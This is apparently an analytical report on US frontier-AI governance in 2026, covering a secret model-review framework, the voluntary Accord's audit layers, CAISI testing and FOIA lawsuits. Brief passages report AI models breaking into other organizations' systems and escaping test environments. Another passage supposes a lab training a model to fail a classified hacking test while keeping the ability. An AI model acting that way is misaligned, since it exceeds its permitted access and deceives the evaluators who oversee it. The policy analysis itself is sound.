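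### Who has read the rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. The AI Now Institute also lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia as having access to the details. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the room on August 4. The White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had seen the draft, but did not name them.

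Smaller labs and most open-model developers were not invited, but despite the exemption they still have a stake in what the rules say. Some of the companies Nolan describes do not know whether they could submit an open model, and they worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Others see an advantage in facing fewer obstacles than the market leaders. Semafor reported a more basic concern, that companies will not volunteer for a review they know nothing about, which would undermine the scheme.

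When Axios asked whether any other governments would count as trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. Protect Democracy argued in its court filing that California lawmakers were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. Several senators have written to the administration with questions about the framework. According to The Next Web, more than 25 advocacy groups from the left and right have asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy favors the biggest labs.

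The administration has not made clear whether the framework is classified. In August, the White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Protect Democracy took this as an acknowledgment that the framework was unclassified. But in the October index, the government relied partly on the exemption for national security secrets to withhold the entire document. It may have classified the framework after the meetings. Or the text may always have had classified passages, in which case the companies' staff either held security clearances or saw a version without those passages.

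According to the index, the framework is a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government had released none of its text as of November 6 and appears not to have released any since.

### Does a voluntary review work as licensing?

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they act and lets the government punish those that act without it. The framework is not a licensing system by that definition, because no lab has to submit a model. In Section 3, Trump also disclaimed any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is the administration's main answer to its critics, with whom it has not engaged in much detail.

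The disclaimer only rules out using that section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing, although Axios wrote in June that the order "explicitly barred" such licensing. A later section leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, including export control. Commerce could therefore require Anthropic to get a license on June 12 without contradicting the order.

The critics' case depends on the two powers working together. The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system, and that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. But a lab deciding whether to submit its next model knows what Commerce did to Anthropic, and that OpenAI got its broad launch after officials approved it. Some business lawyers saw the problem before the directive or soon after it. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form", and Mondaq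 warned that staying out could bring national security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

Some evidence points the other way. Commerce acted against Anthropic over a specific reported flaw and withdrew the controls within three weeks. There are no reports of officials punishing a lab for skipping the review. Axios's sources also expected the review to exclude many companies with less advanced systems.

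On balance, the critics are right about a small group of companies. For a lab with a model that officials consider dangerous, submitting it is the only safe choice, whatever the order calls it. Such a lab is in one way worse off than a license applicant, who can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to add those protections, including mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Without them, it warns, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders could not rule it out because the partners' names are withheld.

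A lab releasing a covered model without a review would be the clearest test of the licensing claim. If officials did nothing, the scheme would be as voluntary as they say. But outsiders do not know which models are covered, so they could not recognize such a case.

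## What do voluntary commitments commit anyone to, and who checks?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public and fills a single page apart from the signatures, but outsiders can barely check whether the six companies are keeping their promises. Earlier pledges to the White House had the same weakness. The labs' testing agreements with CAISI are even harder to check because their texts are unpublished.

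### The Accord's four layers

The signed page bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news-agency account that quotes or paraphrases most of it. Each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking into other systems.
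2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from all the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Mascellino links the language about hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had described tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

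The outside auditor's findings therefore go to the company's directors. The reported terms do not require anyone to publish them or show them to the government. The signatories nevertheless wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology. That seems unlikely unless companies choose to release more than they promised.

The auditor's task is also narrow, because it is only to check whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a lab logs every network connection its models make during testing, and an employee reads the logs each Friday. On Monday a model breaks into another company's server. The auditor later finds that the logs are complete and were read on schedule, and can truthfully report that the control operated as intended. A conscientious auditor would also point out that weekly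 reading is too slow to stop a break-in, but the Accord does not require auditors to judge the design of a control.

Listed companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors work to common standards under a regulator's supervision, and investors can read their opinion in the annual report. The Accord has no equivalent standards, supervision or published opinion.

### The task force

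The Accord names no enforcer and sets no penalty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that, on the day of the signing, Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it and that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, would lead it.

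The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. It has to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI, and the charter's adoption started a 120-day period for doing so that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, adds that the task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers, which will cover "model control and accountability" among other risks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force also told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

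The Accord gives officials no power to act on that warning, so any punishment would have to come from powers they hold in their other jobs. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has long sued firms that broke their own privacy policies. A lab that announced an audit and never commissioned one might face a similar case. The Pentagon can stop using a lab's models, and one of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon official who defended dropping Claude from classified work. But officials can choose when to use these powers, so they could punish a lab that is out of favor and overlook the same lapse at another.

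### The dates set on December 3

On December 3, the task force and the six companies met and agreed on the first deadlines. Semafor first reported the news, citing an administration official, and the White House published the commitments on X later that evening (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The table lists each commitment and what an outsider could check.

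| Due | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Nothing, unless the company or the White House confirms it |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself, if the announcement is public |
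| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Nothing, unless the company reports on the meeting |
| No date | Finish an audit | Nothing, unless the company publishes the findings |

The deadlines are in an odd order. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would presumably check, and the board committees may review compliance before any auditor has finished. The companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting for that review, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

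Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, also points out that there is no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice, and that the "critical areas" they must cover are undefined. The second criticism is a little harsh, since the September text gave examples, but a company can still decide for itself what an area such as cybersecurity includes.

Faisal also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, a trade group founded by leading labs, rather than with each one separately. This may help the companies agree on common standards, but it could also make it harder for officials to notice one company falling behind if they hear only the group's shared position.

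### CAISI's testing agreements

Unlike the Accord, CAISI's agreements give the government direct access to the models. According to NIST, the 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for testing and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The government's scientists would work closely with their British counterparts, who have their own memoranda with labs, to prepare feedback for the companies.

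NIST presented the tests as building on the voluntary commitments that labs had made to the Biden administration and on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The memoranda remained in effect, but without the legal duty they had supplemented.

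The Commerce Department later renegotiated both memoranda, and the agreements it added in May 2026 brought the number of partner companies to five. Meta and Nvidia, which signed the Accord, were not among the five. Without the texts, outsiders cannot tell what the renegotiation changed, whether a lab must hand over every major model, how long testers have with it, or whether a lab can object to a public report.

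The results go first to the developer, and NIST's 2024 announcement did not promise the public anything. The institute and its British counterpart did publish reports that year on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could download without anyone's agreement. CAISI now has agreements with more labs than it had in 2024, but a White House directive of June 2026 curbed its public reports.

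### How well did companies keep earlier pledges?

The most detailed evidence concerns the 2023 White House commitments, eight promises that sixteen companies eventually made to the Biden administration. The promises included having people attack the companies' models to find flaws, protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), and developing ways to mark AI-generated content.

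*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) grades sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average slightly above half. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum (then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

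These scores depend on what companies disclose, so they do not directly measure whether companies kept their word. A lab could guard its weights well, say nothing about it and score zero, and labs have good reason to keep quiet about security. The promises were also often vague, so the researchers had to decide what would count as keeping them, and another team might have been stricter or more lenient. Apple signed a year after the first companies did, which may explain part of its low score. A high score does not prove that the pledge changed anything, because OpenAI might have done the same work without it.

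The researchers' more important finding is that the companies made their promises in public, but nobody set up a mechanism to monitor them or to tell the public what had happened. More than two years later, Wang and colleagues still found it highly uncertain what the companies had done to fulfil their promises. The Accord added auditors, and the task force has since added dates, but there is still no mechanism for telling the public what happened. The Accord also covers fewer companies. Its six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both made the 2023 commitments.

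A pledge is easier to check when it is a pledge to publish something. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could look for the documents and see that xAI had posted only a draft by the Paris summit. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. That promise is far more important, but it is nearly impossible to check from outside because the public does not see the models a lab considers building or the risk estimates behind its decision.

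### The case for promises

Voluntary commitments can take effect faster than laws. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. The Accord's signatories are due to have auditors about three months after signing. This speed is an advantage when models are already breaking into other people's systems, although it will matter less if the audits take a long time and have no deadline.

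A second argument is that companies are more candid with people who cannot punish them. Some evidence for this is that several labs let government scientists at CAISI test unreleased models when no statute required it. The record on incidents is more mixed. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed embarrassing failures, but on the day of the signing, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outsiders know only about the incidents that companies disclose or journalists uncover, so they cannot tell how candid the labs are overall.

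Supporters can also argue that lawmakers should learn what works before they write it into law. The signatories seem to agree, since the Accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". That is sensible, because nobody yet knows which kinds of audit reliably catch a dangerous model. But Congress can learn from voluntary audits only if somebody reports the results. If only company boards see them, lawmakers in 2028 will be able to learn roughly as much about the audits as Wang and colleagues could about the 2023 pledges.

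### The case against

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and 19 other organizations asked Senate leaders in a September 16 letter for binding safety standards set by the government. They acknowledged that voluntary agreements had made AI development more visible, but argued that such agreements "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also wanted independent audits to be mandatory. The Accord, signed thirteen days later, provides for independent audits but does not make them mandatory.

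The same organizations urged Congress not to give up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards. This reflects a broader worry that voluntary promises will replace laws, and some reactions to the Accord suggest that they might. Basu writes that the Accord makes self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of safety failures, and reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as mission accomplished. Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

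So far there is little evidence that the Accord has displaced legislation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to turn it into law or regulation. At least one signatory had already asked for binding rules. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Accord's lack of a sanction and its lack of published results are stronger objections, because both are visible in the terms.

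Some existing laws require what the Accord leaves voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to issue a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and report serious incidents to the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Much of what the Commission receives is confidential, so the public learns less than the regulator does. The Accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because SB 53 does not require an outside audit. But a Californian can read a lab's safety framework and complain to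 the attorney general if the lab ignores it, while nobody outside the company has a comparable right to see an audit under the Accord.

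## When is secrecy justified, and what does it cost?

When only a company's directors can read an audit, the secrecy mostly protects the company. Other secrets in these deals protect the public. For example, if a government published its test of a model's hacking ability, hackers could use it to practice.

The economist Andrea Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes two reasons for keeping information from the public. Enemies and competitors would see it too, and officials may do a worse job when people watch them. Governments mostly cite the first reason, but economists have worked out the second in more detail.

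### What governments have reason to hide

A strong score on the classified hacking test can delay a model's release, so a lab that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while keeping its hacking ability. The law professor Jonathan Manes warns in *Secret Law* (2018) that this kind of argument can justify hiding almost any rule, because people can exploit almost any rule they know. Police forces publish their policies on the use of force even though a suspect might take advantage of them. Manes accepts secrecy only where evasion is easy and would defeat the rule's purpose, not just make officials' work harder. The hacking test probably meets that standard.

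The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret do not apply to the rest of the review framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Hiding the rules from the public also does little to prevent gaming, because the companies with the strongest motive to game them have already read them.

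Officials also argue that publishing the rules for a secret program would expose the program. Manes takes this argument seriously for detailed rules, such as how to install a particular surveillance tool, but much less so for general ones. Before 2013 the US government refused to release its rules for handling Americans' messages that the NSA collected while spying on foreigners. Those rules revealed nothing about whom the agency was targeting or how, and the government has since published them with some redactions. The argument also fails when the activity is already publicly known. Officials withheld their legal case for drone killings for years while discussing the strikes with reporters.

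OpenAI published several clauses of its classified-network deal within a day, so the wording of a limit on surveillance is very unlikely to be a military secret, though the targets a model picks out and the networks it runs on may well be secret.

Companies hand officials unreleased models, customer lists and evidence of their own weaknesses. If these leaked, a lab could stop cooperating, since most of these arrangements are voluntary. CAISI is especially exposed because its testers depend on labs for access. But this argument justifies secrecy only for what a company hands over, not for the rules the government writes.

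Defenders of the unpublished framework have also told The Daily Signal's sources that the document is still evolving. Officials need room to argue over drafts, but Manes argues that a rule already in force is no longer a draft, and that officials can publish the outcome with the debate redacted.

The table applies the main arguments to the four layers of a deal.

| Argument for secrecy | Existence | Terms | Government's reasons | What happens under the deal |
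|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs could game a published test | Does not apply | Covers the test tasks and the threshold | Covers any explanation that describes the tasks | Covers detailed scores |
| Enemies could learn about operations | Applies only to covert programs | Covers technical details, not general limits | Covers reasons that rest on intelligence | Strong until the operation is over |
| Companies would stop sharing secrets | Applies briefly, before a product launch | Covers prices and designs | Covers reasons that describe an unfixed flaw | Strong for model weights and unreleased abilities |
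| Negotiators would posture | Weak | Covers drafts, and sometimes the final text | Covers arguments made during the talks | Weak |

### Why watched officials can do worse

David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) presents a mathematical model of negotiators acting for people who cannot be sure their negotiator is on their side. If those people can watch the talks, even a loyal negotiator has a reason to prove his loyalty by taking a harder line than the facts justify, and more talks collapse. If they see only the outcome, he can give way on one point to win another without looking disloyal. But a disloyal negotiator then also has more room to give things away.

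*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* reaches a similar result about skill. In its model, unskilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when the people they represent can watch, because they want to appear skilled. Those people see the final deal even when the talks are private, so the model supports private talks followed by publication and gives no reason to hide a signed contract.

The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down in February after the dispute reached the press, as Stasavage's model would predict. But the two sides disagreed about real uses of Claude, so the talks might have failed in private too.

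Prat models experts who want to look competent, and he distinguishes between seeing what an expert decides and seeing how the decision turns out. His abstract example translates easily to testing AI models. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and half of all evaluators are talented. A talented evaluator always recognizes a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one. A mediocre evaluator guesses every time.

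If the public sees each evaluator's verdict and later learns the truth, an evaluator who calls a dangerous model safe has proved that he is mediocre. A false alarm doesn't hurt his reputation, because talented evaluators raise false alarms as often as mediocre ones do. So every evaluator always says "dangerous", whatever he thinks, and is right half the time. If the public learns only whether the verdict was right, he does best by following his own judgment, and he is right five times in eight. The public then gets better decisions and learns something about which evaluators are good.

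However, Prat shows that letting people see an expert's decisions does harm only when one decision would make the expert look much better than the other. Otherwise, it leaves the decisions unchanged and helps people judge the expert. He also assumes that the public sees outcomes, and finds that the more likely people are to see them, the more safely they can see decisions too. In classified AI deals, outcomes are usually the most closely hidden part, so his model cannot justify hiding both decisions and outcomes. It better supports temporary secrecy. Prat notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom-of-information law, lets citizens see the papers behind a decision only once officials have put it into effect.

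### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an official is negotiating a testing agreement, and the lab wants the right to delay publication of any flaw the testers find. This clause serves the public poorly. A delay is sometimes warranted because the flaw will take months to fix, but the official cannot explain that without pointing hackers to the flaw.

The public believes there is an 80% chance that the official is faithful to it. Faithful officials concede the clause only when it is warranted, which is 30% of the time. Captured officials, who put the lab first, concede it 90% of the time.

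In this example, 80 out of 100 officials are faithful and 20 are captured. A weak clause is what 24 of the faithful officials and 18 of the captured ones concede, while the rest secure a strong one. The public's trust is the probability it assigns to an official being faithful, which starts at 0.8. If the public sees a weak clause, its trust falls to 24/42, or 0.57. If it sees a strong clause, its trust rises to 56/58, or 0.97. If the terms stay hidden, its trust stays at 0.8.

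Publication is clearly useful so far, but suppose officials fear the drop in trust to 0.57 so much that they always refuse a delay. Captured officials have to refuse too, since conceding would expose them. Every agreement then has a strong clause, whoever negotiated it, and trust stays at 0.8. The public learns nothing from publication, and the 30 deals in every 100 that warranted a delay don't get one.

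It has also prevented some bad deals. If captured officials grant every warranted delay, their other concessions are unwarranted, which amounts to 12 bad clauses per 100 deals. Losing 30 good clauses to stop 12 bad ones is worthwhile only if a bad clause does more than two and a half times as much harm as a good one does good. That is unlikely for delayed security reports, but it may well be true for a clause on mass surveillance.

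A reviewer with clearance could read the official's reasons and tell the public only whether the concession was warranted. A warranted concession would leave trust at 0.8, because both faithful and captured officials would have made it. An unwarranted one would reduce trust to zero, because only captured officials make those. Faithful officials would then lose much less by conceding when they should, and the flaw would stay secret. They would still be tempted to refuse, because a strong clause would bring them trust of 0.97, unless the reviewer also reported unwarranted refusals. This works only if the reviewer can judge the reasons and the public believes the reviewer.

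Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) that officials make better decisions when they have to give reasons, even if only people inside the government will read them. These officials write partly for later administrations, for allies and for an imagined public that might one day see the file. Manes is less hopeful about internal checks, because he thinks officials are most careful when they expect outsiders to check their work.

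### Errors, favors and trust

Surveillance provides the clearest evidence of the harm secrecy does. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain records "relevant to an authorized investigation". From 2006, a secret court accepted the government's argument that this covered nearly every American's phone records. Two senators who knew this could only hint at it in their public warnings. In 2012 the Senate voted 54 to 37 against an amendment to disclose the court's important opinions.

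Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the agency's phone-records program in 2013. Computer scientists soon showed that analysts could probably search the calling histories of millions of people, although the agency had flagged only a few thousand numbers as suspicious. An appeals court ruled the program illegal, and in 2015 Congress narrowed the law. Manes argues that none of this would have happened if the government's interpretation of the law had stayed secret.

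Public disclosure does not always end a secret program, though officials may also fear that it will. Manes points out that after journalists exposed President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping, Congress largely approved it and gave the phone companies immunity.

The review framework could contain mistakes as serious as those in the phone program. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute says outsiders "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" and cannot see which firms helped shape the framework.

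If some of those firms are shaping the rules to suit themselves, that is favoritism, and experiments suggest that private talks encourage it. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman found that subjects who had to compete for favors from those in power used private channels to strike deals. When all communication was public, people competed less and the results were more equal. Labs competing for officials' goodwill are in a similar position, but the subjects had no voters to impress, so the experiment does not refute Stasavage. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* finds both effects in world trade disputes, arguing that privacy helps governments settle but also lets them strike deals at other countries' expense.

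Secrecy damages trust most when officials can choose what to hide. In the illustration, hidden terms left trust at 0.8, but only if all deals are secret. If officials may publish when they like, those with a strong clause will do so, and people will take silence to mean a weak one. Trust in a silent official then falls to 0.57, the same as if he had published the weak clause. The Trump administration has this choice, and it posted the Accord but withheld the framework. Outsiders can therefore reasonably assume the worst about the framework, even if its seven pages turn out to be harmless.

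### Secret law

Secret law is particularly worrying because people cannot follow, challenge or vote on rules they have never seen. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, studied it in all three branches of the US government in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015). According to the Federation of American Scientists, his definition covers legal authorities that require compliance but are "classified or otherwise withheld from the public".

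Even Congress produces secret law. In *How Americans Can Regulate Secret Lawmaking by the U.S. Government* (2016), Rudesill counted 68 statutes over 36 years whose text appears to give legal force to parts of 94 classified documents. He does not call for ending all secrecy, and he accepts that publishing surveillance rules might help targets escape. He mainly argues that secret rules should always give way to public law as the public understands it.

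Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for US intelligence agencies, objected to a similar claim about classified annexes to intelligence bills. He wrote that only the annexes' spending schedules are law, and that the rest states a committee's views. The Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI* accepted the correction but quoted a committee staff member who said the agencies follow the rest anyway. By Litt's standard, Rudesill's total may include documents that are mostly not law, though their spending schedules would still be secret law.

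Commerce's June 12 letter to Anthropic fits Rudesill's definition of secret law well, because Anthropic had to obey it and the government never published it. The review framework fits only if its critics are right that labs cannot safely refuse. An any-lawful-use clause involves secret law less directly, because an unpublished legal opinion, like the one in the San Diego example, settles what the contract allows. A 2026 Lawfare article calls the wider trend "regulation by contract", in which the rules for military AI are increasingly set by agreements with individual vendors that were not designed for public accountability.

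Manes suggests judging a secret rule by how much it affects the public, how far it departs from published law, how much detail officials have disclosed, how long the secrecy will last and how many people know the secret. The framework does badly on most of these. It affects who can use the most capable models and when, and the government has withheld its entire text and set no date for releasing it. In its favor, the June order made its outline public, and several companies have read the document. The classified test does better, because it is narrow and officials have disclosed its purpose.

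### The double black box

AI may also make existing secrecy harder to oversee. Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025), in *The Double Black Box*, a podcast about Deeks's book of the same name, describe one black box inside another. The outer box is the secrecy around national security, and the inner one is the AI system, whose users often cannot tell how it reached a result. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, explains how this weakens the usual checks. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially when a contractor trained it. Lawmakers may not know that an AI tool produced an intelligence report, and so may not know what to ask.

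*Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a post on the blog Higher Education Whisperer, objects that engineers can build systems that explain their decisions. Such explanations would help only if they matched what the system did, and an overseer without access to the system cannot check that. Patel makes a stronger objection. The government has released redacted surveillance court opinions about programs it had long hidden, she points out, so it can probably publish more about military AI than people assume.

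The inner box also does not justify hiding a contract, because anyone can read a clause on domestic surveillance without understanding the model. Deeks's argument is strongest for what happens under a deal. Amodei, for example, could see into neither box when he said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike on Iranian schoolchildren.

In *Secrecy Surrogates*, Deeks (2020) hoped that outsiders who know the government's secrets could act as a check on it. In her account, they can do this only while the government needs their cooperation. Patel doubts that AI companies will act as a check, since they push for military AI and resist regulation. Anthropic tried to do so while the Pentagon still depended on Claude for classified work, but it had little bargaining power left once the Pentagon had moved most of that work to other companies' models.

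## What can freedom-of-information requests bring out?

People don't need a security clearance to request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In 2026, two lawsuits tested how much the law can reveal about deals with frontier labs. The Intercept obtained redacted copies of the Pentagon contracts it had requested. Protect Democracy requested the framework for reviewing AI models and received no pages.

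### How a request works

1. **Request.** Anyone can write to a federal agency and describe the records they want. The agency has to search for them, but it does not have to answer questions or write anything new.
2. **Reply.** The agency has twenty working days to tell the requester what it will release, what it will withhold and why. It can take ten more in "unusual circumstances", such as a need to consult another agency. An agency that misses the deadline pays no fine, but the requester can then go straight to court.
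3. **Expedited processing.** A requester can ask to jump the queue by showing a "compelling need". Journalists and advocacy groups usually have to show that their main work is informing the public and that the public urgently needs to know about some government activity. The agency has ten calendar days to decide. If it agrees, it must handle the request "as soon as practicable", which is not a date.
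4. **Appeal.** A requester who gets a refusal can appeal to a higher official in the same agency, who has another twenty working days.
5. **Lawsuit.** A federal judge then decides afresh whether the agency may withhold the records. The agency has to justify its refusal, and the judge can read the records in private.
6. **Vaughn index.** The agency usually has to produce this list of withheld records during the lawsuit. It takes its name from a 1973 case and lets requesters argue about documents they have never seen.
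7. **Separable parts.** Even if a record contains exempt material, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado cites the usual test, under which an agency may hold back harmless passages only if they are "inextricably intertwined" with exempt ones.

Agencies often miss these deadlines by months. They received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, a million more than they had received a decade earlier, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The backlog also reached a record, and the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Adam Marshall, who wrote the article and has represented journalists in FOIA cases for more than a decade, says many reporters now use the law only for projects with deadlines as long as a book's.

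These totals are at best a rough guide to requests about AI deals, because a large share of all requests come from people seeking their own immigration files.

### The exemptions that matter here

Four of FOIA's nine exemptions come up repeatedly in deals between governments and AI labs. Since 2016, an agency has needed more than an applicable exemption to withhold records. It must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, according to one White House office's rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations.

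Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Judges can question a classification, but they usually defer to officials on what would harm national security.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute bars release. The Department of Justice keeps a list of the statutes that courts have accepted, and notes that courts sometimes disagree about the same one. Two such protections bear directly on AI deals:

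- For other transaction agreements, the contract form the Pentagon used in July 2025, a defense statute shields a company's proposal, and any business plan or technical information it submitted in confidence, for five years after the department receives them. The labs' 2025 proposals could therefore stay secret until 2030. The statute does not shield the signed agreement.
- For cooperative research and development agreements, which federal laboratories sign with companies, a separate statute protects the company's trade secrets and confidential business information. It also allows the laboratory to keep some of the joint results secret for up to five years. If any of CAISI's testing agreements are of this type, its findings about a lab's model could be out of reach for that long. A bare memorandum of understanding brings no such protection.

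Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court made the exemption much easier to use. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department for individual stores' food stamp revenue. Under the old test, the government had to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The court held that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private, at least where the government has promised to do the same, and left open whether that promise is necessary. A lab can now usually satisfy the test by keeping its commercial information private.

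But the exemption covers only what the government got from a company. In 2010 a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans to banks, because the Fed had generated those details itself by making the loans.

Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. It covers officials' deliberations before a decision, legal advice, and communications involved in advising the president.

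### The Intercept's contracts

The Intercept sued with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Biddle writes that the request covered only final contracts, not drafts. This was a shrewd choice, because officials can hardly call a signed contract with an outside company an internal deliberation, and the five-year protection for proposals does not cover it.

The lawsuit brought out the July 2025 agreements and their amendments, but only one contract for the classified networks, OpenAI's. The Intercept can still ask the judge to review whether the redactions, including the blacked-out section on oversight of OpenAI's system, are justified.

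The dispute over "minimal refusal rates", the clause that OpenAI denies signing, showed a different limit of FOIA. The released pages came without explanation, and FOIA did not require the Pentagon to say which version of the contract was in force. The Intercept was able to ask a Justice Department lawyer because it was already in court, but the answer stood for only hours. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, later suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released documents and the real contract. If he is right, the department answered a request for signed contracts with an unsigned one, and a requester without a lawsuit might never have found out.

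### Protect Democracy's request for the framework

According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the group sent nearly identical requests on August 7 to the White House cyber office (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the text of the review framework and of the terms for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, as well as the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for both programs. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks and thresholds, and it asked all four offices to expedite the requests.

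ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than twenty days because of "limited resources". Commerce and the Treasury did not reply in time. The science office told the group to deliver its request by other means, which restarted that office's response period on August 25.

Protect Democracy appealed ONCD's answer and sued on September 1, three days before three of the four offices were normally due to reply. It could sue that early because the ten-day limit for deciding whether to expedite the request had already passed at those three offices. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order, requiring the government to finish its search by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30.

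Such orders are uncommon in FOIA cases, as Protect Democracy admitted, but judges have granted them when records would be of little use later. The group cited orders for documents about the census before the count closed and about an impeachment while it was under way. It argued that new models were constantly going through the review, and that Congress would soon decide whether to renew the information-sharing law that GOLD EAGLE relies on. Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a declaration in support, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

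The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority.

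The government answered on October 30, 84 days after the original request. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full. The letter and Vaughn index are on Protect Democracy's website. The table follows the summary in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
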